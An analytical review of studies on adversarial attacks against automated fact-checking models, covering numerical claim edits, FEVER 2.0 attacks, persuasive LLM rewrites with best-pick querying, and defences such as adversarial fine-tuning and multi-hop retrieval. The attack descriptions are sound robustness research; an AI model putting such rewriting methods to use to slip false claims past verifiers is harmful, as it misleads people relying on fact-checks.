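The paper concludes that the gains extend to unseen kinds of edit and indicate "robust numerical decision boundaries rather than memorised edits". The table appears to support this conclusion for approximation, range and random replacement, and partly for negation. It does not support it for masking or for converting digits to words, where the model did worse than before any training.

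### Rejecting claims that are still true

A verifier can score well on label-flipping edits by comparing numbers or by rejecting any altered claim. The paper also reports accuracy on label-preserving edits, and notes that this accuracy fell for some kinds of edit omitted from training, but it does not combine the two scores. Averaging them gives a fairer measure, because a verifier that rejects every claim gets 100% on label-flipping edits and 0% on label-preserving ones, for an average of 50%.

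The calculation is possible for three kinds of edit. Each cell gives accuracy on label-flipping edits, then on label-preserving edits, then the average.

| Kind of edit | No training | Training on the other five kinds | Training on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85.1 / 80.5 / **82.8** | 97.8 / 54.0 / **75.9** | 95.7 / 89.2 / **92.4** |
| Range | 82.4 / 85.3 / **83.8** | 95.3 / 65.8 / **80.5** | 95.8 / 93.2 / **94.5** |
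| Digits to words | 69.6 / 87.4 / **78.5** | 62.0 / 93.1 / **77.6** | 96.3 / 91.2 / **93.8** |

On all three edits, the model that had not been trained on the edit scored no higher than the model before any training. The model trained without approximations rejected nearly every false "about" claim, but it also rejected 64 of the 139 true ones. Part of the apparent transfer is therefore a tendency to reject altered claims, whether true or false. Training on the edit itself raised the average by 10 to 15 points, because accuracy rose on both true and false claims.

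Because the test sets are small, the differences between the first two averages have a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, assuming the scores are independent. The deficits for range and digits to words could easily be due to chance, and the deficit for approximation is borderline. The comparison shows no sign that training on other kinds of edit helps with a kind left out of training, but it does not firmly establish that it hurts.

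The training method looks better when compared with the clean fine-tuned model. That model averaged about 52% on each of these three kinds, because it answered "true" almost regardless of the number. Training on the other five kinds raised the average by 23 to 28 points. Training on some kinds of edit therefore helped with others, but mostly by reversing damage from clean fine-tuning.

The untrained model's scores also have a weakness, because the study left out answers that its software could not read. The model did not give its verdict in the required format on 17.9% of the label-flipping claims and 10.3% of the label-preserving ones, while the fine-tuned models almost always did. Counting every unreadable answer as an error would lower the untrained model's averages to roughly 70%, below those of the models trained on five kinds of edit, but some of the verdicts in those answers may have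 been correct.

A second baseline, the same untrained model prompted with two worked examples, gave unreadable answers less than 3% of the time. Its averages were 81.0% for approximation, 82.2% for range and 78.1% for digits to words, again slightly above those of the models not trained on these edits.

The researchers also repeated the study without compressing the models. Models trained without approximation or range edits again scored below the untrained model on average, by 10 and 14 points respectively. For digits to words, however, training on the other kinds of edit raised the score from 66.6% to 77.5%. The uncompressed untrained model is an unreliable baseline because it gave unreadable answers to more than half of the label-flipping claims.

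### Training on a single kind of edit

The tendency to reject altered claims is clearest in models trained on only one kind of edit. The table gives the average of label-flipping and label-preserving accuracy, calculated in the same way. Italics mark results on the kind of edit the model was trained on.

| Trained on | Approximation | Range | Digits to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8% | 83.8% | 78.5% |
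| Approximation | *95.0%* | 82.6% | 62.7% |
| Range | 81.7% | *96.3%* | 67.6% |
| Digits to words | 82.7% | 65.0% | *96.1%* |
| Random replacement | 77.0% | 56.1% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 67.3% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Masking | 59.7% | 58.4% | 56.0% |

Only one of the 15 results on a kind of edit not used in training is higher than the untrained model's. The label-flipping scores alone make transfer look much better than it was. After training on random replacement, for example, the model rejected 94% of the false ranges but also 82% of the true ones. Every altered claim in its training data was false, so the model had no examples from which to learn that a number can change form and remain correct.

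A mixture of edits reduces this problem but does not remove it. About 90% of the altered claims available for training are false, compared with 72% of the unaltered ones, although the researchers may have balanced the final sample differently. According to Joshi and He, label-flipping edits help a model that is not sensitive enough to changes, and label-preserving edits help one that is too sensitive. The numerical results suggest that label-preserving edits help only with the forms used in training, since a model that had learned to accept true ranges still rejected many true approximations.

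Prompts can produce the same tendency. In a 2025 experiment, Aarnes and Setty added six short examples of altered claims, all labelled "false", to the prompt. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, accuracy on false ranges rose from 80.3% to 89.4%, but accuracy on true ranges fell from 62.2% to 44.4%. The average of the true and false accuracies fell by more than 4 points for ranges and changed by less than 2 points for approximations and digits-to-words edits.

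The exception in the table is evidence of real transfer. The model trained only on random replacement was not trained on claims with numbers written as words, yet it improved on both the false ones (from 69.6% to 76.9%) and the true ones (from 87.4% to 94.9%). If it had only learned to reject altered claims, its score on the true ones would have fallen.

Training also worked well when random replacement was the omitted kind. Random replacement has no label-preserving version, but it leaves the number in digits, so unaltered true claims are a reasonable substitute. The model trained on the other five kinds rejected 94.0% of the claims with random numbers and accepted 95.8% of the unaltered true ones, compared with 87.0% and 86.4% for the untrained model. Some of the gain on true claims probably comes from learning how QuanTemp's fact-checkers label claims, but the model had clearly not started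 rejecting everything.

The gain on negation, from 27.3% to 67.3% accuracy, was the largest for any kind of edit left out of training, but it is harder to interpret. Negation had no label-preserving version, so the study cannot show whether the model interpreted the minus sign correctly or just rejected claims containing an unfamiliar symbol. The test also had only 52 claims.

### Masking as a labelling convention

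Accuracy on masked claims hardly rose when the training data contained none, but we can learn little about numerical reasoning from this result. "The unemployment rate fell to ####" gives no number for the evidence to contradict. A verifier with three labels could reasonably answer "not enough information", but the study allows only "true" and "false", and it labels every masked claim "false".

Untrained models often interpret the symbols differently. Aarnes and Setty read the models' written reasoning and found that they treated the mask as a blank, filled it in from the evidence and accepted the completed claim. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a masked claim about a state's spending on vehicles after finding the figure in the evidence. When the prompt included an example that labelled a masked claim "false", Qwen3-32B's accuracy on masking rose from 16.4% to 67.6%. The example showed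 the model which answer the researchers wanted, but a single example cannot have taught it much arithmetic.

Masking therefore distorts the comparison with commercial models. The paper reports that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B far outperforms GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received no special training. The table gives the paper's average accuracy on label-flipping edits, then the average recalculated without masking, and then without masking or negation. The recalculated averages weight each kind of edit by its number of test claims.

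| Verifier | All six kinds | Without masking | Without masking or negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 62.8% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 74.0% | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on all six | 88.4% | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all six | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

When masking is left out, GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy rises from 74% to 87%, which more than halves its gap to the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest fine-tuned model loses its lead over both commercial models. The case for leaving out negation too is weaker. Models in the 2025 study often dismissed the minus sign as a typing error, as a human reader might, but a negative percentage does state a different value, so the "false" label is easier to defend than it is for masking.

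The larger fine-tuned model still has an advantage. It also accepted 91.4% of the altered claims that were still true, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. However, GPT-5.4 Pro accepted only 78.1% of the unaltered true claims, so some of its errors may come from applying a stricter standard than the fact-checkers did. A model fine-tuned on the dataset learns the fact-checkers' standard as well as the edits.

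### Evidence that the models compare numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* argues that adversarial fine-tuning teaches models to compare quantities, not just to recognise signs of editing. The first of its three good reasons is that training on all six kinds of numerical edit improved accuracy on both false and true altered claims. A model that had only learned to spot edited text would have become worse at accepting the true ones.

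The second is that the gain was largest for numbers close to the original. The researchers grouped altered claims by how far the new number was from the old one. They reasoned that a model that relied on signs of editing would improve equally at all distances, or most where the change was most obvious. The table gives their results for the model trained on all six kinds of edit. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the untrained model's error rate disappeared.

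| Change in the number | No training | Trained on all six | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 96.1% | 5.9 | 60% |
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| More than 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

The gains in percentage points support the authors' interpretation, but the untrained model already caught almost all large changes, which left little room for improvement. Training removed the smallest share of errors when the number had changed by 10% or less. Still, a model would struggle to reach 95.5% accuracy on such small changes without comparing numbers at all. The figures also include claims that were false before editing, which a model can reject without noticing the altered number.

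This is also not a held-out test, because the model had trained on every kind of edit in it. Rozen and colleagues found that BERT generalized poorly when comparing numbers outside its training range, including numbers from 1,000 to 9,999. The Qwen3 models are far larger and had more varied training, but the 2026 study has no equivalent test on an unfamiliar range of numbers.

The third reason is that the gains carried over to Spanish. The researchers tested their English-trained models on 2,633 Spanish claims, using every kind of edit except masking. For the model trained on all six kinds of edit, accuracy on label-flipping edits rose from 73.7% to 97.1%. Accuracy on label-preserving edits barely changed, from 79.0% to 79.6%, so the model caught more altered numbers without rejecting more true claims.

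The model trained without approximations did better in Spanish than in English. It scored 98.8% on false Spanish approximations and 64.6% on true ones, an average of 81.7%, while the untrained model averaged 75.7%. This result favours transfer, but the size of any gain is uncertain because the untrained model's average rests on only 37 readable answers for the false claims and 51 for the true ones. Across all kinds of edit, three quarters of the untrained model's answers to label-flipping Spanish claims were unreadable.

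Fine-tuning showed no gain in accuracy on AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims. The untrained model scored 95.3% on the claims for which it gave a usable verdict, and the model trained on all six kinds of edit scored 93.2% on the full set. On the claims that both models answered, the difference could be due to chance. But the fine-tuned model always gave a usable verdict, whereas the untrained model failed to do so 37.5% of the time.

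### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

All six edits change the claim, not the evidence. VitaminC, the dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, allows the opposite test because it pairs the same claim with older and newer versions of a sentence. Schuster and colleagues had already found that verifiers often miss such changes to the evidence. Their FEVER-trained classifier changed its verdict on only 56% of the contrastive cases, and on 86% after they added VitaminC to its training data.

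The 2026 study selected 11,887 claim-evidence pairs from VitaminC in which the revision changed a number. They include 5,227 cases where one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. For these cases, the table also gives the share in which the model labelled both versions correctly. The last column gives accuracy on the QuanTemp claims, altered and unaltered together.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC | Both versions correct | QuanTemp |
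|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | not reported |
| Edited QuanTemp claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC revisions | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

After training on edited claims, the model scored 12.6 points lower than the untrained model when the evidence changed. The researchers counted unreadable answers as errors this time, which favours the fine-tuned model. On readable answers alone, the untrained model scored 96.7%.

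According to the researchers, the fine-tuned model was checking whether two numbers were roughly equal instead of whether one was larger than the other. For example, it accepted a claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million" although the evidence gave the figure as $24.9 million. Across the 5,227 cases, it wrongly accepted the claim 31.5% of the time when given the refuting version and wrongly rejected it 15.0% of the time when given the supporting version. The untrained model made each mistake in fewer than 9% of cases.

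Checking whether the numbers in the claim and the evidence are roughly equal works well for the edited QuanTemp claims, where false numbers usually differ clearly from the evidence and true approximations stay close to it. This rule fails on VitaminC, where Schuster and colleagues had suggested that annotators use wording such as "more than *z* confirmed cases" instead of exact values. For these claims, a verifier has to determine whether the number in the evidence is above or below the limit, even when the difference is small.

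This is almost the opposite of the earlier mistake on approximations, where a model that hadn't been trained on them rejected numbers that were close enough to be true. A model trained on approximations instead accepted numbers that were close but false. In both cases, the model applied a rule that suited its training edits to claims that needed a different rule.

Other differences may also have contributed to the drop. VitaminC's evidence is usually a single sentence of about 26 words, much shorter than QuanTemp's documents. The untrained model also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before answering, while the fine-tuned model gave only a verdict. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model to extract and compare the numbers step by step, it still gave only a verdict, and its accuracy fell to 75.0%. A prompt that explained the mistake about limits raised accuracy to 85.2%, still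 below the untrained model's score.

Training on VitaminC solved the problem there but did not prepare the model for edited claims. According to the paper, the trained model's accuracy on QuanTemp was 80.9%, lower than the untrained model's, and it labelled only 57.9% of masked claims correctly. The model could not have learned the labelling convention for masks from VitaminC, which explains some of its errors on masked claims. But it also scored just 72.7% on QuanTemp claims whose numbers had changed form but not value.

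Training on both datasets removed the trade-off. The model trained on both scored slightly higher on each dataset than the model trained on that dataset alone, and both differences were larger than chance would explain. One 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to handle changes to either text. But it needed examples of both, so its scores do not show how it would respond to a change that neither dataset contains.

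## Attacks that demand new reasoning or use persuasive rewriting

A verifier can mislabel a claim because it follows a misleading cue or because it lacks an ability the claim requires. Debiasing makes a verifier rely less on phrases such as "did not", but it does not teach it to subtract years or combine facts from two pages. In Ravichander and colleagues' divisibility task, for example, BERT stopped relying on the targeted cue but still did no better than guessing.

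### Repairs built for particular attacks

Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, wrote 1,000 claims for the FEVER 2.0 competition, about 42% of all the claims in it, and rebuilt their own fact-checking system to handle them. Many of the claims test abilities that fact-checking systems lacked. For example, one claim is that the Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when Indiana joined the Union. To check it, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, look up the dates of his death (1841) and Indiana's statehood (1816), and compare them.

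The rebuilt system picks Wikipedia pages one at a time, taking into account those it has already picked. It selects sentences in the same way and predicts a label after each one. A separate program applies fixed rules to dates. Given the claim that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", it calculates 2012, compares this with the date 1991 in the evidence, and labels the claim "refuted".

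The table compares the rebuilt system with the team's baseline, which also used BERT. It gives FEVER scores, so a supported or refuted claim counts as correct only if the system also found the right evidence. The numbers of claims are inferred from the published percentages.

| Attack | Claims | Baseline | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined in one claim | 59 | 17% | 41% |
| Added detail that Wikipedia cannot settle | 25 | 48% | 80% |
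| Date expressed in another way | 142 | 27% | 42% |
| Facts from several pages | 86 | 20% | 17% |
| Order of events from several pages | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous name | 24 | 58% | 71% |
| Word replaced by a related one | 84 | 25% | 26% |

These gains came from redesign and hand-written rules rather than adversarial training, since the team trained the system only on ordinary FEVER claims. The gains also aren't evidence that the system would resist unforeseen attacks, because the team designed the changes with the tested attacks in mind. For instance, the date rules cover much the same patterns the team used to generate the altered dates.

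The first three gains are statistically significant, but the gain on claims with an added detail could also come from the new system answering "not enough information" more readily, since every such claim has that label. For joined facts, both systems found the evidence 92% of the time, so the improvement came from how the new system used it.

On claims that need evidence from several pages, the rebuilt system found all of it more often (45% of the time, up from 29%), but its label accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Hidey and colleagues suspect that it learned a bias in the claims or labels. The baseline's advantage also seems to have come partly from luck or cues. The baseline labelled 48 of the 86 claims correctly, but 31 of those labels did not count towards its FEVER score because it lacked the right evidence. The rebuilt system had only 14 such labels, which accounts for most of the drop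 in accuracy.

Both systems scored zero on claims about the order of events. One such claim was about whether the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The rebuilt system found the right two pages, including Bobby Orr's, but could not work out that his birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

Some of the remaining errors come from flawed claims. The competition's organisers judged only 81% of the team's claims to be well formed, with the correct label and evidence, so even a perfect system would probably have lost points.

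On the full FEVER 2.0 test set, the rebuilt system scored 36.6%. A system by Christopher Malon, which had none of these repairs and handled only claims needing a single page, scored 37.3%. The gap is about 8 of 1,180 claims and could easily be due to chance. On ordinary claims, the rebuilt system scored 68.8% to Malon's 57.4%, so its 11-point advantage disappeared under attack. Verifiers trained with VitaminC scored far higher on FEVER 2.0, but they were tested with gold evidence and without the third label.

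Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that their design "may require addressing each type of attack individually as adversaries adjust their techniques".

### Finding the missing page

A more general fix is to improve the search for evidence. In *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, Aly and Vlachos (2022) give the example of the claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The claim doesn't name the actual host, Seth Meyers, and searching for its words would lead to pages about Iraqi comedians.

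Their system, AdMIRaL, first retrieves pages that match the claim and selects the most relevant sentences. It then matches each part of the claim to those sentences. If a part has no match, a language model uses the claim and the sentences found so far to generate the title of another page to read. For the Emmy claim, the awards page names Meyers, and his page gives his nationality.

Aly and Vlachos trained AdMIRaL on FEVER alone and tested it on the attacks from *DeSePtion*. For claims that needed two pages, its top five results included 74% of the needed pages, compared with 54% for its first search alone. This is good evidence that a new ability can carry over to attacks absent from training. However, the test measures only whether the system found the pages, and Hidey and colleagues' results show that a system can find more evidence and still give worse labels. Aly and Vlachos also note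 that the logic behind their matching step does not suit time ranges or numbers, so AdMIRaL does not solve the problem of ordering events.

### How many attacks have a defence

The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* matches known attacks to published defences.

| Target of the attack | Known attacks | Attacks with a listed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | 10 |
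| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Claim-evidence pair | 2 | 1 |

A defence listed in the survey does not necessarily work. Seven of the ten claim attacks are the ones in Hidey and colleagues' table. One of them involves the order of events, where the score stayed at zero, and the survey elsewhere describes that attack as unsolved. The survey also lists replacing words with related ones as a defended attack, although the score rose by only one claim out of 84.

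The other three attacks reword claims by rules or by paraphrasing, and the survey lists CLEVER as the defence. Xu and colleagues designed CLEVER to counter claim-only cues, not these attacks, and its benefit was small when another team repeated the test. Yet the survey leaves out VitaminC, which did help on FEVER 2.0. The count of 13 defended attacks is therefore only a rough guide to how well verifiers can resist them.

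### Rewriting claims to persuade

Language models have made it easy to rewrite a whole claim fluently. In January 2026, *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* tested whether rhetoric can mislead a verifier. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, rewrote claims using techniques common in propaganda, such as appeals to popularity, slogans and vague wording. The researchers started with 23 techniques and kept 15 after checking whether the claims' labels were still correct after rewriting.

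The researchers tested three verifiers: RoBERTa and two larger language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each one on clean data from FEVER or from FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables. Each claim was labelled either true or false. For comparison, the researchers also tried six older kinds of edit, including typos, swapped words, paraphrases and synonyms.

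The table gives accuracy with gold evidence. Synonyms were the most damaging of the older edits in every row. "Average" covers all 15 persuasion techniques, while "best pick" is the accuracy when an attacker can query the verifier and choose the most damaging version of each claim.

| Verifier and dataset | No attack | Synonyms | Persuasion, average | Persuasion, best pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
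| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Synonyms lowered the verifiers' scores by 2 to 10 points, and the average persuasive rewrite lowered them by 9 to 18. Unlike with numerical edits, clean fine-tuning does not seem to cause the drop. Llama-3-8B fell from 89.3% to 77.1% on FEVER without being trained on it, much like the fine-tuned version.

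The collapse under the best pick is less surprising given that the attacker gets 15 attempts at each claim. RoBERTa mislabelled 23.6% of the rewritten FEVER claims. If its errors had been independent, it would have labelled all 15 versions correctly for only about 2% of claims. It did so for 16.4% because the errors cluster on the same claims. The older edits allowed only one attempt per claim, so the fair comparison is with the average over all the rewrites.

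The average also combines very different results for true and false claims. Among FEVER claims that RoBERTa had originally labelled correctly, rewriting made it accept 7% of the false ones and reject 39% of the true ones. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 4% and 45%. Most of the new errors were therefore rejections of true claims, a tendency that also appeared after training on numerical edits. Someone spreading false information would benefit more from getting a false claim accepted, which was rare unless the attacker could choose the most effective version. With that choice, RoBERTa accepted 76% of the false FEVER claims and 43% of the false FEVEROUS claims.

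Most of the techniques rarely got false claims accepted when the verifier had gold evidence. Eight of the 15 succeeded less than 5% of the time on both datasets. Vague wording was the most effective, succeeding 38% of the time on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. The researchers suggest that it worked less well on FEVEROUS because the evidence there is richer.

### Whether rewritten claims keep their meaning

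An attack shows a weakness in the verifier only if the correct label stays the same after rewriting. To check this, annotators used the evidence to label a sample of 690 rewritten claims, without seeing the originals. The researchers dropped eight techniques that kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer. For the other 15, 90.2% of the sampled claims kept their label, 1.6% changed to the opposite one, and 8.2% could no longer be settled from the evidence. A verifier that can answer only "true" or "false" cannot correctly label the unsettled claims.

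These faulty rewrites could explain about half of RoBERTa's 18-point drop on FEVER. If RoBERTa had got all of them wrong and done as well as before on the rest, it would still have scored about 85%. It actually scored 76.4%, so the average attack did expose a real weakness.

The best-pick results are harder to trust because the attacker selects whichever rewrite misleads the verifier, which favours faulty rewrites. If a tenth of rewrites are faulty and the faults are independent, about 79% of claims have at least one faulty version among their 15. The researchers checked a random sample of rewrites, not the ones the attacker picked.

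The original labels can be wrong too. One of the paper's ten examples of successful attacks starts from the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, which is labeled false. The evidence printed beside it calls the album her "third major-label record", so the verifier's new answer, "true", was correct.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this problem can inflate an attack's success. They had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways, then broke each original claim into small statements and automatically checked whether the rewrite still expressed all of them. The check agreed with human judgements on 87.5% of 400 pairs.

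The next table shows the results of rewriting claims to make them more complex, in the style of Hidey and colleagues, or to remove details. Each cell gives the share of rewrites that misled the verifier, followed by the share that did so while keeping the original false statement.

| Rewriting | Language model | BERT verifier | Gemma-7B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex | GPT-4.1 | 57.1% / 51.7% | 8.0% / 7.5% |
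| More complex | Mistral-7B | 90.0% / 15.1% | 68.3% / 8.8% |
| Details removed | GPT-4.1 | 25.1% / 1.5% | 41.1% / 2.1% |
| Details removed | Mistral-7B | 49.9% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 0.3% |

Removing details almost never produced a valid attack, because it usually removed whatever made the claim false. Mistral-7B's complex claims looked far more effective than GPT-4.1's until the check excluded claims that changed the original statement. In a further test, GPT-4.1 repaired 40 faulty rewrites that had misled a verifier. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still misled the verifier.

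The complex claims GPT-4.1 wrote were mostly valid, and they misled BERT about seven times as often as they misled the much larger Gemma-7B. This fits the idea that a stronger model can have an ability that debiasing cannot provide. But all the claims were false, so a verifier could have done well on the test by rejecting anything complicated.

### Defences against rewriting

The persuasion study did not test a defence. It leaves training on persuasive claims to future work and warns that such training may not restore robustness.

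Systems that search the web have a similar gap. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checking systems that combine a language model with web search. Older attacks that misspell or disguise words succeeded 4% to 12% of the time. Attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the claim, with checks that the meaning stayed the same, succeeded 19% to 31% of the time and cut one system's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%. Ou and colleagues propose fine-tuning on pairs of original and rewritten claims but did not try it.

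None of these studies trains a verifier on one kind of rewriting and tests it on another. The closest 2026 experiment, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, covers only changes to numbers and always supplies gold evidence. It leaves open whether the gains would survive incomplete search results. This matters for persuasive claims because persuasive rewriting also makes evidence harder to find. On FEVER, the average persuasive rewrite lowered the share of gold evidence among a keyword search's top five results by 17 percentage points.

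The 15 persuasion techniques would suit such an experiment, because researchers could train on some and test on the rest. The training data would need many true claims in persuasive language, since rejecting those was the verifiers' most common mistake.
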